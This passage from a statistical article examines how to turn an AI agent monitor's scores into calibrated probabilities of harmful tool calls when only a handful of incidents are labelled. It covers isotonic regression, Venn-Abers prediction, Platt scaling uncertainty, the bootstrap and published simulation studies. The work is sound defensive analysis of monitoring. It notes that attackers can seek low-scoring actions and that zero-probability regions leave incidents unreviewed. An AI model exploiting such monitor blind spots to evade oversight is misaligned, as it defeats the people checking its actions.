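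The one-in-six chance is an average over all the samples of five incidents that might have occurred. For a particular sample, the chance depends on how low its lowest incident scored. If incidents in the example followed a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 2, only 7% of future ones would score below −5. But a developer doesn't know that distribution, and if incidents are independent, the chance exceeds 45% for one sample in 20.

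The risk also grows with each new incident. Among k old and m new incidents, the probability that a new one has the lowest score is m/(k + m). With five old incidents, there is an even chance that at least one of the next five falls in the region where the map gives zero.

If the isotonic map gives a probability of zero to a call that turns out to be an incident, the log loss is infinite. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the map gave to the outcome that occurred, and one infinite value makes the average over all calls infinite. Vovk and Petej calibrated six kinds of classifier on nine benchmark data sets, and plain isotonic regression had an infinite log loss in every case. The problem is easy to miss in squared error, because an incident given a probability of zero adds only 1 to the total, or 0.0001 to the average over 10,000 calls.

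Exchangeability may not hold in deployment. Agents take on new tasks, and an attacker who learns what the monitor catches will look for actions that score lower. Reviewers who mostly check high-scoring calls will miss low-scoring incidents, so the lowest score among known incidents will be higher than the lowest among all incidents. If the developer then stops reviewing calls that the map assigns a probability of zero, nobody will find the incidents that would correct the map.

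### A top step that depends on one label

The top step contains one incident, at score 1, and two benign calls with higher scores. If a second reviewer relabels the incident as harmless, it no longer starts a new step, and all three calls join the step that starts at −1. That step then has one incident among 64 calls. Changing one label out of 10,000 therefore lowers the probability for the highest scores from 33% to 1.6%, a factor of about 20.

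The effect of the relabelling depends on the threshold. At 1%, the developer would block every call scoring −1 or higher with either map. At 10%, the developer would block the three highest-scoring calls with the original map and none with the relabelled one.

The top step also depends on how many benign calls have high scores. One extra would lower it to 25%. The score distribution gives an expected 2.3 benign calls above a score of 1, but about one sample in ten would have none, which would put the top step at 100%. Software commonly extends the end steps outwards, as the experiments in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) do, so a new call with a score of 6 gets the same probability as one with a score of 1.

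On a small slice of data, both ends of the isotonic map can fail at once. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) notes that when every negative scores below every positive, isotonic regression returns only 0 and 1. This would happen with the earlier tool if it had 200 benign calls and one incident scoring above them all. Software can detect that Platt scaling has no finite slope on these data, but isotonic regression has no equivalent sign of failure because 0 and 1 are a valid solution.

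### Repairs to the staircase

Clipping the zeros to a small number ε keeps the log loss finite, but it means the developer sets the probability for 69% of the traffic without data. If ε is one in a million, the expected number of incidents among those 6,911 calls is 0.007; if ε is one in 10,000, it is 0.7. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, call clipping ad hoc and leave it out of their experiments.

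One of their reviewers proposed adding two dummy calls, a harmful one that scores below every real call and a benign one that scores above them all. In the example, this raises the bottom step to 1/6,912, or 0.014%, and lowers the top step to a quarter. It also assumes that the record is missing one incident and that the monitor scored that incident below every real call, which is a strong assumption when there are only five real incidents.

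Another option is to merge the end steps with their neighbours. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) recommends checking the smallest and largest estimates and merging steps by hand where they seem to overfit. Here the bottom two steps would combine to 0.011% and the top two to 2 in 64, or 3.1%. Relabelling the incident at 1 would then only halve the top probability. However, all scores from −1 upwards would get the same probability, so the developer would lose the monitor's ranking in the range where they most need it.

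Smoothing assumes that the true curve has no jumps. Leathart and colleagues describe a method by Jiang and others that draws a smooth rising curve through representative points of the staircase. If we represent each step by its median call and join these points with straight lines, the lowest point is at a score of −6.8 with a probability of zero. Calls between −6.8 and −5 now get a small positive probability, but about 35% of the traffic still gets zero. The method also keeps the heights of the chosen points, each still based on at most one incident.

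The linear interpolation in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, does even less, because it only fills the gap between the last labelled call on one step and the first on the next, and with 10,000 calls most of those gaps are tiny. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) used this interpolation in their experiments for *Beyond sigmoids* and still describe isotonic regression as prone to overfitting on smaller data sets.

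A Bayesian version puts a prior on the height of each step. The simplest kind acts as extra calls. A uniform prior, under which every height from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, adds one incident and one benign call to each step. A prior centred on the base rate might instead add one incident and 1,999 benign calls. Keeping the step boundaries fixed, the arithmetic gives:

| Map | Below −5 | 1 and above | Expected incidents in the 10,000 calls |
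|---|---|---|---|
| Plain staircase | 0 | 33% | 5 |
| Two dummy calls | 0.014% | 25% | 5.8 |
| End steps merged | 0.011% | 3.1% | 5 |
| Uniform prior on each step | 0.014% | 40% | 10 |
| Base-rate prior on each step | 0.011% | 0.1% | 2.4 |

All four repairs give similar values for the bottom step, because its thousands of benign calls limit how high the value can be. The repairs differ by a factor of 400 at the top step. The three calls there carry little weight against any prior, so the developer's choice of prior determines the value. The uniform prior adds six imaginary incidents to the five real ones and doubles the expected total, even though it sounds neutral.

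A more careful Bayesian fit would also average over where the steps begin. Silva Filho and colleagues mention a related method from Naeini and Cooper that combines many near-isotonic maps, which allow small dips in probability but penalise them. This can soften the jumps between steps. But calls that score below the lowest-scoring incident are already in order, so every map, and so their average, leaves them at zero.

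### Venn-Abers prediction

Vovk and Petej introduced a method that reports how far the staircase depends on the label of the new call itself. They called it Venn-Abers prediction, after the general framework of Venn prediction and the initials of the five statisticians who published the pooling algorithm in 1955. For a new call with score s:

1. Add the call to the labelled data as benign, fit the staircase, and read off its height at s. This is p₀.
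2. Add it as an incident instead, fit again, and read off the height at s. This is p₁.
3. Report both numbers.

Suppose a new call scores 2 and the two highest-scoring benign calls score between 1 and 2. If the new call is benign, it joins the top step, which then has one incident among four calls, so p₀ = 25%. If it is an incident, no benign call scores above it to lower its estimate, so p₁ = 100%. Plain isotonic regression gives a single estimate of 33%, with no indication of how uncertain it is.

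A developer who needs a single number can use the formula that Vovk and Petej derive for log loss. It minimises the worst-case extra loss from not knowing which of the two probabilities to use:

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

| Score of new call | Plain staircase | p₀ | p₁ | Single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| −1.5 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 100% | 57% |

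Vovk and colleagues show that the single number always lies between Platt's two softened labels, which are 1/9,997 and 6/7 in the example, so it is never 0 or 1. When harm is rare, though, p₀ is close to zero and the formula returns almost exactly p₁, the higher of the pair. Repeating the calculation across the whole score range gives roughly 16 expected incidents per 10,000 calls, more than three times the five that occurred. Replacing the pair with a single number therefore brings back much of the overestimate that recalibration was supposed to remove.

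Vovk and Petej advise against replacing the pair, because the gap between the two numbers indicates how uncertain the estimate is. A developer could let the call run if both numbers are below the threshold, block it if both are above, and send it to a reviewer if the threshold lies between them. At a 1% threshold, this rule would send about 200 benign calls in the example to review and block about 60.

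If the labelled calls and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, one of the two probabilities is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated, meaning that among calls where that probability equals p, a share p are harmful. The calibrated probability is p₁ if the call is harmful and p₀ if it is benign, so a developer would have to know the label in advance to pick the right one. The true probability for a particular call is also not guaranteed to lie between p₀ and p₁.

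The guarantee also doesn't make the pair useful. Vovk and Petej point out that a predictor can still satisfy it while ignoring the scores and reporting k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1) for every call, where n is the number of labelled calls. In the example, these are 0.05% and 0.06%, a narrow and valid pair that is the same for a routine file read and a deleted database.

*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that the gap between p₀ and p₁ shrinks rapidly as the calibration set grows, and *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that each of the two probabilities becomes calibrated individually in large samples. But p₁ is always 100% for a call that scores above every labelled call, however many calls the reviewer has labelled.

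The guarantee also assumes independent draws from an unchanging distribution, and several harmful calls from one confused session would violate that assumption. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), which applies the method to predicting when drivers will change lanes, acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold for its application but still uses the intervals to communicate uncertainty. A developer could likewise use them in an agent monitor, without relying on the guarantee, to warn that the labels provide little evidence about a call.

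## How far refitted tail probabilities move

For a call that scores 2, the Platt fit gives 17% but, unlike the Venn-Abers pair, doesn't show how uncertain that is. To find out, we have to calculate how much the fitted line would change if the same deployment had produced a different set of five incidents.

### The standard error

The calculation starts from the weight w = q(1 − q), which measures the information each call adds to the fit and also appears in Firth's penalty. King and Zeng use this weight to explain that an extra event adds more information than an extra non-event because events tend to have fitted probabilities closer to one half, where the weight is largest.

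When harm is rare, w is almost equal to q, and the sums that determine the uncertainty become simple. With k incidents whose scores have mean m and variance v,

Σ w ≈ k
Σ w·z ≈ k·m
Σ w·z² ≈ k·(v + m²)

The first two are the conditions that the Platt fit meets. The third holds if the straight line is correct, because the fitted probabilities then match the spread of the incident scores as well as their mean. Arranging the sums in a two-by-two matrix and inverting it gives the uncertainty of the intercept and slope:

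Var(a) = (v + m²)/(k·v)
Var(b) = 1/(k·v)
Cov(a, b) = −m/(k·v)

The recalibrated log-odds at a score s is a + b·s, so its variance is Var(a) + 2s·Cov(a, b) + s²·Var(b). Collecting terms and taking the square root,

standard error at s = √( (1 + (s − m)²/v) / k )

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the level. The term (s − m)²/v comes from uncertainty about the slope, and it grows as the score s moves away from the incidents' mean m.

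The number of benign calls does not appear in the formula. Doubling it doubles the number of terms in each sum, but the fit then lowers the intercept until every q is about half as large, so the sums stay the same.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved the result for any number of inputs. As the data grow and events become rarer, the variance of the estimates shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of events, not the number of cases. With one input, his variance matrix reduces to the formula above. He also simulated data sets of 1,000 to 1,000,000 cases, lowering the event rate so that the expected number of events rose only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the slope fell by a factor of about nine, close to the eightfold rise in events and far from the thousandfold rise in cases.

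A developer can therefore discard most of the benign calls before fitting, as long as they correct the intercept afterwards. In another of Wang's simulations, with 100,000 cases and about 400 events, keeping a little over a tenth of the non-events was almost as accurate as keeping them all. Copying the incidents doesn't help, and Wang shows that making a random number of copies of each event can increase the variance, by up to 25% when the average is one extra copy. Copying every incident ten times would barely change the slope, but software that counted the resulting 50 rows as 50 incidents would report a standard error about a third of the correct size.

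The number of benign calls matters more when the monitor separates harm well. Goldman and Zhang derive the extra variance in the slope from having a finite number of benign calls, and it grows exponentially with the squared distance between the two classes. In the constructed example, the incidents' mean is two standard deviations above the benign mean, and this extra variance raises the slope's standard error by only about 7%. At that separation, holding the extra error to 0.1 would take about 7,000 benign calls. At three standard deviations, it would take about two million.

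### The range with five incidents

In the example, k = 5, m = −2 and v = 4. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors (SE) either way in log-odds, so its ends are the estimated odds multiplied and divided by exp(1.96 × SE). The last column applies to a map that keeps the slope at 1 and moves only the intercept.

| Score | Platt fit | Factor in the odds, each way | 95% band, Platt | 95% band, intercept only |
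|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.007% | 7.1 | 0.001% to 0.05% | 0.003% to 0.02% |
| −2 | 0.37% | 2.4 | 0.15% to 0.9% | 0.15% to 0.9% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 3.5 | 0.8% to 9% | 1.1% to 6% |
| 2 | 17% | 7.1 | 3% to 59% | 8% to 33% |
| 4 | 60% | 16 | 9% to 96% | 38% to 78% |

At a score of 2, which is two standard deviations above the incidents' mean, the true probability could be from 3% to 59%. This range narrows slowly with more incidents. With ten incidents and the same mean and variance, it would be 5% to 45%, and with 50 incidents, 10% to 27%. At the example's base rate, finding 50 incidents would require reviewing about 100,000 calls.

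Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, translate such a standard error into a number of similar cases. They ask how many cases with exactly this score someone would need to observe directly to know the probability equally well:

effective sample size = 1 / ( (standard error)² · q(1 − q) )

The answer is seven calls for a score of 2 and about 1,400 for a score of −2. Thomassen and colleagues fitted a model of death after a heart attack to 1,214 patients, 28 of whom arrived in shock. The effective sample sizes for the patients in shock ranged from 22 to 56, so it would be misleading to tell one of them that the prediction rested on 1,214 patients.

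Even the seven calls are hypothetical. On average, a sample of 10,000 calls like these contains fewer than one with a score above 2, so nearly all the evidence about such a score is extrapolated from lower scores along the straight line. Thomassen and colleagues state that the measure is valid only if the model is correct, and they acknowledge that extreme extrapolation can produce a large effective sample size because the predicted probability gets close to 0 or 1. In the example, the effective sample size falls to about four calls at a score of 6, then rises to about 80 at a score of 10, where the developer has no data.

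### Keeping the slope fixed

If the developer keeps the monitor's slope and refits only the intercept, the slope term disappears and the standard error is 1/√k at every score. With five incidents, this gives a factor of 2.4. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) gives a matching formula for the ratio of observed to expected events. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √((1 − φ)/(N·φ)), where N is the number of cases and φ is the share with an event. For rare events, this also reduces to 1/√k.

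The narrower band is valid only if the slope hasn't changed. Suppose the correct slope in deployment is 0.7, because real incidents look more like routine work than the test incidents did. With the same number of incidents, the true probability at a score of 2 is 4.8%, but the intercept-only map gives 17%, with a band from 8% to 33%. Collecting more incidents narrows the band around the wrong value. With 50, it runs from 13% to 21%.

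At a score of 2, the intercept-only map, which keeps the slope fixed, has a smaller typical error in log-odds than the Platt fit as long as its bias is smaller than the random error the Platt fit adds by estimating the slope. With five incidents, this holds if the correct slope is between about 0.75 and 1.2. Outside that range, the Platt fit is better on average, despite its wide band. A developer can't tell from five incidents which case applies, because the 95% interval for the fitted slope is 0.56 to 1.44.

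### Removing one incident

Removing one incident and refitting shows the uncertainty more concretely. Owen's result makes this easy because, with many benign calls, the slope depends on the incidents only through their mean score. Without the incident that scored 1, the mean falls from −2 to −2.75, so the slope falls to 3.25/4 = 0.81. The intercept then follows from requiring the probabilities to add up to four, the number of remaining incidents.

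| Incident removed | Slope | Probability at score 2 | Score at which harm reaches 10% | Benign alerts per million calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 17% | 1.4 | 110 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 6.6% | 2.5 | 10 |
| −1 | 0.94 | 11% | 1.9 | 40 |
| −2 | 1.00 | 14% | 1.6 | 70 |
| −3 | 1.06 | 17% | 1.4 | 100 |
| −5 | 1.19 | 24% | 1.1 | 190 |

The incidents at the two ends have the most influence. Removing the lowest-scoring one raises the probability at the top of the range, even though it leaves one fewer incident, because the line fitted to the remaining four is steeper. A developer who decides that the call at −5 was harmless after all would therefore assign a higher probability of harm to calls that score 2.

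The last two columns show the effect on a developer who blocks every call with at least a 10% probability of harm. With all five incidents, the cut-off is a score of 1.4 and the monitor blocks about 110 benign calls per million. Depending on which incident is missing, that number falls to about 10 or rises to about 190. If harmful calls follow the distribution in the example, there are about 500 per million, and cut-offs of 2.5, 1.4 and 1.1 would stop about 6, 22 and 30 of them.

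These refits share most of their incidents, and five new incidents could move the cut-off further. Given the standard error, the score at which harm reaches 10% could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 4.3. The monitor would block about 1,100 benign calls per million with a cut-off of 0.1, and fewer than one with a cut-off of 4.3. A team using the fitted map to plan its review staffing would have little idea how many alerts to expect.

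A lower threshold is easier to place because it falls closer to the incidents' mean. At a 1% threshold, the fit with all five incidents blocks about 6,200 benign calls per million, and the leave-one-out refits block between 2,600 and 5,400. The 95% range is still wide, from about 700 to 20,000.

For most calls, however, the uncertainty doesn't change the decision. At a score of −6, the probability is uncertain by a factor of seven either way, but even the upper end is far below 1%. About 98% of benign calls have a 95% band entirely below 1%, so the developer would let them run anyway. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) uses this idea to measure the effect of uncertainty as the expected loss in net benefit (the value of correct alarms minus the harm from false ones) from estimating the model on a limited sample. For a monitor, that loss comes from the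 small group of calls whose bands include the 1% threshold.

### Why the formula is optimistic

Wang's theorem describes what happens as the number of events grows without limit, and *A Selective Review on Statistical Methods for Massive Data Computation* (2024) restates it with the same condition. Five events are far from that limit. In the smallest of Wang's simulations, with 20 expected events, the mean squared error exceeded its theoretical value by about 25% for the intercept and 21% for the slope. With 40 or more events, the excess was at most 11%. He didn't simulate fewer than 20, where the excess is likely to be larger.

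The band is also symmetrical in log-odds, although the uncertainty of a small count is asymmetrical. The true rate could be lower than the estimate by a factor of 3.1 or higher by a factor of 2.3 under the exact Poisson limits used earlier, whereas the band allows a factor of 2.4 in both directions.

The formula also assumes that the incident scores have the variance v implied by the fitted line, which is 4 in the example. The five scores match it only because I constructed them that way. Real incident scores could have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 2, and five scores are too few to rule that out. Their mean would then vary more from one set of five to the next, and the factor at a score of 2 would be 16 instead of 7. If the five incidents came from only two sessions, k might be closer to 2, which would raise the factor to about 22.

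The formula covers only the uncertainty from a limited sample. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) separates this from model uncertainty, which comes from choices made in building the model, and applicability uncertainty, which comes from differences in measurement and between populations. The paper fitted models of ovarian cancer and compared their predictions for the same 100 patients. Larger training samples reduced the first kind of uncertainty considerably, but the other two stayed large and could be far larger than the first. The monitor's probabilities also vary with the fitting method. At a score of 2, the Platt fit gave 17%, softened labels gave 8.5% and isotonic regression gave 33% on identical data. The Platt fit's standard error doesn't account for these differences, or for the possibility that next month's tasks will differ from last month's.

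Published sample-size rules can also underestimate how many cases are needed. Riley and colleagues' widely used formula for clinical prediction models calculates the number of cases needed to keep overfitting below a target level. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) shows that this number is too low when a model separates the classes well, because the formula relies on the weights q(1 − q) being similar across cases. In the example, the weight at a score of 2 is about 2,000 times the weight at −6.

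### What the bootstrap does with five incidents

The bootstrap is a common alternative when a formula for the uncertainty looks doubtful. It draws 10,000 calls at random from the 10,000 labelled ones, with replacement, so some calls appear several times and others not at all. It refits the map to that sample, repeats both steps thousands of times, and uses the spread of the results as the estimate of uncertainty.

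Each incident has a 63% chance of appearing in a given resample. About 10% of resamples contain all five incidents, 20% contain only two different ones, 6% contain only one, and 0.7% contain none. When a resample contains none, the best-fitting intercept is minus infinity and the fit fails.

The model can usually be fitted without an error message to a resample with only one distinct incident. If that incident is the call at −5, four copies give the same slope as one, 0.25, by Owen's result. The probability at a score of 2 is then between about 0.07% and 0.3%, depending on the number of copies. If the only incident is the call at 1, there is a 14% chance that the resample leaves out both of the benign calls that score higher, which separates the data and makes the slope infinite. Software that silently drops failed fits would make the results look more stable than they are.

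The bootstrap can also make the spread too small. No resample contains an incident that scores below −5 or above 1, although the next real incident may well fall outside that range. With k incidents, the variance of the mean incident score across resamples averages (k − 1)/k of the correct value, so with five incidents it is 20% too low. Running more resamples doesn't fix this. If the developer draws five incidents each time, there are only 126 possible combinations, and most contain three or four of the original incidents.

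The bootstrap is still useful for showing when a probability is too unstable to use for setting a threshold, such as when it ranges from 0.1% to 50% across resamples. But the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled values are not a reliable 95% interval, because they depend heavily on a few resamples dominated by one or two calls.

### Why calibration checks miss the tail

The most basic calibration check compares a map's average probability with the observed share of events. It can't catch a bad map on the data used for fitting because, as Puhr and colleagues note, an ordinary fit always makes the two equal. All six maps in the leave-one-out table pass this check on their own data, although their probabilities at a score of 2 range from 6.6% to 24%.

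Comparing expected and observed incident counts would be a real test on fresh data, but another 10,000 calls would contain only about five more incidents. Even if the recalibration map were perfect, the observed count could easily differ from the expected one by a factor of two. Checking the slope has the same weakness, because its standard error on the new data would be about 0.22, too large to distinguish a slope of 0.81 from the correct value of 1.

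A calibration plot groups calls by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of its calls that were incidents. If the developer makes ten groups of 1,000 calls, the top group contains every call that scores above about −3.4, including four of the five incidents, so its observed rate is 0.4%. The Platt fit predicts 0.38% for this group, the refit without the highest incident predicts 0.25%, and the refit without the lowest predicts 0.35%. These rates correspond to 3.8, 2.5 and 3.5 incidents. An observed count of four is compatible with a true mean from 1.1 to 10.2, so the plot gives no grounds for rejecting any of the three fits.

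Narrower groups would contain too few calls to solve the problem. A group for scores above 1.4, where the Platt fit gives a probability of at least 10%, would contain 1.3 calls on average and be empty in about a quarter of such data sets. If it contained one call, the plot would show either 0% or 100%.

The expected calibration error is even less informative, because it weights each group's gap by the group's share of calls. Calls above 1.4 make up about 0.013% of traffic. If the map were wrong by 50 percentage points for all of them, the expected calibration error would rise by only 0.00006. The standard error of the observed base rate is 0.0002, so random variation in the number of incidents would hide the change.

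To check the tail, a reviewer has to label more calls from the tail. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem for image classifiers, in categories that make up at most 0.1% of the data. Finding a few positives by random labelling can take thousands of images. The paper's method alternates between fitting an isotonic map and using it to choose which images to label next. It estimates the F-score, a measure that combines missed positives and false alarms, as accurately as competing methods do, while using up to ten times fewer labels. The maps from the first few rounds can be unstable, so the method blends them with a starting map based on the classifier's own predictions.

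For the monitor in the example, about 775,000 calls of ordinary traffic would yield 100 that score above 1.4, and the reviewer would need to label only those. If 17 proved harmful, the 95% interval for the group's average probability would be about 11% to 26%, with no need to assume a straight line. Searching only high scores can miss positives that score low, as Poms and colleagues acknowledge, and the 100 labels would include no incidents like the one at −5. The developer could still add the 100 labels to the original 10,000 and refit the line, because logistic regression remains consistent when cases are chosen at random within ranges of the input, as King and Zeng note. This relies on the straight line being correct. If it isn't, the extra labels will pull the fit towards the top of the range and make it less accurate at lower scores.

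## What simulations and resampling studies found

The standard errors in the previous section come from large-sample formulas, which may be unreliable with only five incidents. Researchers usually check such formulas by simulation. They generate many data sets from known probabilities, fit competing methods to each, and measure how far the estimates are from the true values.

The most relevant studies use more events than a monitor's developer is likely to have. Šinkovec and colleagues come closest, with an average of ten events in their smallest data sets. The count varied at random, so about 45% of those data sets would have had nine or fewer, but the results don't report them separately. The smallest expected count was 25 events in Puhr and colleagues' study and about 220 in Phelps and colleagues'. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for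 clinical prediction models*, used real lung-transplant records with about 60 deaths per update. None of the four studies fixed the number of events below ten.

| Study | Smallest expected number of events | Parameters fitted | Events per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Šinkovec and colleagues | 10 | 3 to 16 | 0.6 to 3.3 |
| Puhr and colleagues | 25 | 11 | 2.3 |
| Schnellinger and colleagues, full refit | 60 | 15 | 4 |
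| Phelps and colleagues, Platt scaling | 220 | 2 | 110 |
| Platt scaling in the constructed example | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The constructed example has about as many events per parameter as the smallest data sets of Puhr and colleagues. However, Šinkovec and colleagues warn that this ratio isn't enough to judge a fit, because the results also depend on how strongly the inputs are related to the outcome. A recalibration map has one strong input, while the medical models have up to 15, many of them weak or useless.

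### Penalised fits with 25 or more events

FLIC and FLAC correct the average predicted probability under Firth's penalty. Puhr and colleagues tested whether the two methods also improve the predicted probabilities for individual cases. They simulated 45 scenarios with 1,000 data sets each. Each data set had 500, 1,400 or 3,000 cases, an event rate from 1% to 10%, and ten inputs whose effects were absent, moderate or strong.

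The comparison included ridge regression and two priors, log-F and Cauchy, that pull each coefficient towards zero. The log-F prior has the same effect as adding half an event and half a non-event for each coefficient. The Cauchy prior has heavy tails, so it shrinks large coefficients less than a normal prior would.

The table gives results for 500 cases and 25 expected events. The typical error is the root mean squared difference between estimated and true probabilities, in percentage points. The calibration slope is Cox's test slope, fitted to new outcomes, so a value below 1 means the predictions were too extreme.

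| Fit | Excess in average probability, moderate effects | Typical error, moderate / strong effects | Mean calibration slope, moderate / strong effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0 | 4.0 / 4.7 | 0.43 / 0.80 |
| Firth | 18% | 4.3 / 4.7 | 0.41 / 0.78 |
| FLIC | 0 | 3.8 / 4.4 | 0.48 / 0.87 |
| FLAC | 0 | 3.6 / 4.4 | 0.50 / 0.91 |
| Log-F prior | 0 | 3.9 / 4.5 | 0.45 / 0.83 |
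| Cauchy prior | 0.2% | 3.8 / 4.4 | 0.47 / 0.86 |
| Ridge | 0 | 2.8 / 4.2 | 1.28 / 1.17 |

The average probability in these data sets was about 5%, so even the best fit was typically off by more than half that.

The 18% excess from Firth's penalty should also appear in a monitor. With ten inputs, the penalty adds roughly 5.5 events to the 25 expected, about the same proportion as in the constructed example, where it adds one event to five.

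The low calibration slopes probably won't carry over to recalibration maps. Ordinary logistic regression picked up chance patterns in ten inputs, which made its predictions too extreme on new data. A recalibration map has only one input, and its calibration slope on new data is the true slope divided by the fitted one. If the true slope is 1, the fitted slopes of 0.81 and 1.19 from the leave-one-out refits would give calibration slopes of 1.23 and 0.84. A Platt fit to five incidents is therefore often badly wrong, but its predictions can be too moderate as easily as too extreme.

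Ridge regression had the smallest typical error in 44 of the 45 scenarios because it pulled predictions towards the average. Puhr and colleagues broke down the errors by level of risk for one scenario with 28 expected events, and found that ridge strongly overestimated the low probabilities and underestimated the high ones. FLAC showed a milder version of the same pattern. This pattern is hard to see in the typical error across all cases, because few cases have high probabilities. In a monitor, the probabilities for the most dangerous calls would be too low.

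Ridge's calibration slope also varied widely between data sets. With moderate effects and 25 expected events, its standard deviation was 0.85, compared with at most 0.19 for the other methods in the table. A developer has only one set of incidents, so a method that does well on average over 1,000 data sets may still do badly on theirs.

King and Zeng's estimator had the largest typical error in almost every scenario, although it is meant to reduce individual errors in exchange for a higher average probability. With 25 expected events and moderate effects, its typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 4.0 for ordinary logistic regression.

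With 150 expected events and strong effects, the choice of method hardly mattered, as every method's typical error was between 1.86 and 1.91 points. The simulation provides little evidence about separation, because at most four data sets in 1,000 were separated in any scenario, and Puhr and colleagues left them out to compare all the methods on the same data.

The methods were also fitted to real records of 440 heart-surgery patients, 16 of whom had complications where the surgeon had entered the blood vessel. Eight of the complications occurred among the 90 patients with conventional surgical access and eight among the 350 treated with a closure device. The estimated odds ratio for conventional access compared with the closure device ranged from 3.1 with ridge to 5.7 with ordinary logistic regression. With only 16 events, the 95% interval for the ordinary estimate ran from 1.9 to 17, which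 is much wider than the range across methods.

### Choosing the penalty from the data

Ridge regression needs a penalty strength, which practitioners usually choose by checking how well each candidate predicts held-out data. Šinkovec and colleagues tested six such tuning procedures in 72 scenarios of 1,000 data sets each. The data sets had 100, 250 or 500 cases, event rates of about 10% or 25%, and between two and ten real predictors, with or without five useless ones. Separation was much more common than in the other simulation and affected up to 85% of the data sets in one scenario with about ten events.

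Across data sets, the tuned penalty was mostly negatively correlated with the one an oracle would choose knowing the true probabilities or the true coefficient. This means that tuning tended to give a weak penalty when a strong one was needed, and vice versa.

This happens because the data used for tuning come from the same sample as the data used for fitting, so they share its chance features. If all the incidents in a sample happen to score unusually high, the fitted slope is too steep and needs shrinking. But the held-out incidents also score high, so the steep slope predicts them well and tuning does not shrink it. If one incident happens to score very low, its error dominates the total held-out error, and tuning flattens the slope more than it should.

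Šinkovec and colleagues also repeated their small two-group example 1,000 times, with a true slope of 1 and an average of about ten events in 100 people. Tuning often selected the weakest or strongest penalty available. It selected the weakest in 14.3% of the data sets, which left the slope practically unpenalised and gave meaningless estimates.

A penalty fixed in advance was far more stable. Šinkovec and colleagues used a normal prior under which the odds ratio for one standard deviation of an input has a 95% chance of being between 1/4 and 4. This prior gave accurate coefficients in all the scenarios. When the effects were strong and the model contained no useless inputs, it also gave the most accurate predictions apart from the oracle's. Cross-validation generally gave better predictions when the model included the five useless inputs, but a recalibration map has only one input, the monitor's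 score.

Copying this prior for a monitor would be a mistake, though. The scores in the constructed example have a standard deviation of about 2, so a slope of 1 means an odds ratio of e², or 7.4, per standard deviation. The prior treats such a strong relation as very unlikely. With the same normal approximation as before, the slope and the probability at a score of 2 become:

| Assumed 95% range for the odds ratio | Slope | Probability at 2 |
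|---|---|---|
| no prior | 1.0 | 17% |
| 1/16 to 16 | 0.91 | 12% |
| 1/4 to 4 | 0.71 | 5% |

The range from 1/4 to 4 is reasonable for a medical risk factor but too narrow for a score that another model produced to predict the outcome. Fixing the penalty makes the map more stable, but with five incidents the developer's assumption strongly affects the result.

### Platt scaling against isotonic regression

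The usual rule that isotonic regression needs far more data than Platt scaling goes back to learning curves that Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana published in 2005. Phelps and colleagues provide more recent figures for rare events. They simulated models trained on data from which most negatives had been dropped, then recalibrated them on full data sets of 100,000 or a million cases, of which 0.22%, 2.1% or 11% were positive.

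Four of the maps that they compared matter most here:

- plain Platt scaling, with the raw probability as its input
- Platt scaling with the log-odds as its input, the version used for the example
- an additive model, which replaces the straight line on the log-odds scale with a smooth curve
- isotonic regression

In one set of simulations, the original model was perfectly calibrated for its thinned training data, so the correct map was a straight line on the log-odds scale. Platt scaling on log-odds had the smallest or joint-smallest error of the four maps at every base rate and sample size. With 220 positives, its typical error was 8% of the base rate, compared with 20% for both plain Platt scaling and the additive model, and 37% for isotonic regression.

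In another set, the original model's probabilities were too close to 0 and 1, and no linear adjustment could fully correct them. The table gives the typical error as a share of the base rate.

| Base rate | Positives (approx.) | Plain Platt | Platt on log-odds | Additive model | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 220 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 37% |
| 0.22% | 2,200 | 39% | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| 2.1% | 2,100 | 36% | 15% | 6% | 20% |
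| 2.1% | 21,000 | 36% | 15% | 5% | 7% |
| 11% | 11,000 | 22% | 8% | 2% | 6% |
| 11% | 111,000 | 22% | 8% | 2% | 3% |

More data barely reduces the straight line's error, because the error comes from the line having the wrong shape. Isotonic regression can follow the right shape, but in these simulations it needed somewhere between 2,200 and 11,000 positives to beat the straight line. The additive model gained almost nothing with 220 positives and a lot with 2,100 at the higher base rate. Phelps and colleagues, in the version published in 2025, recommend the additive model on log-odds where plain Platt scaling isn't justified. A developer with five incidents has far too few for the additive model's extra flexibility to help.

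The same simulations tested a correction that uses no labels, the exact shift calculated from the fraction of negatives kept. When random noise was the original model's only fault and there were 220 positives, this shift was almost as accurate as Platt scaling on log-odds, and both had errors of 28% of the base rate. When the original model's predictions were too extreme, the shift's error was four times the base rate. A known shift can therefore match a fitted correction when labels are scarce, but only if the original model's slope is about right.

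These comparisons are somewhat noisy. With a perfect original model and a 2.1% base rate, the error of Platt scaling on log-odds rose when the calibration set grew from 100,000 cases to a million. More data can't cause that when the calibration map has the right shape, so the increase must be due to chance. Most of the gaps between methods in the table are much larger than this increase.

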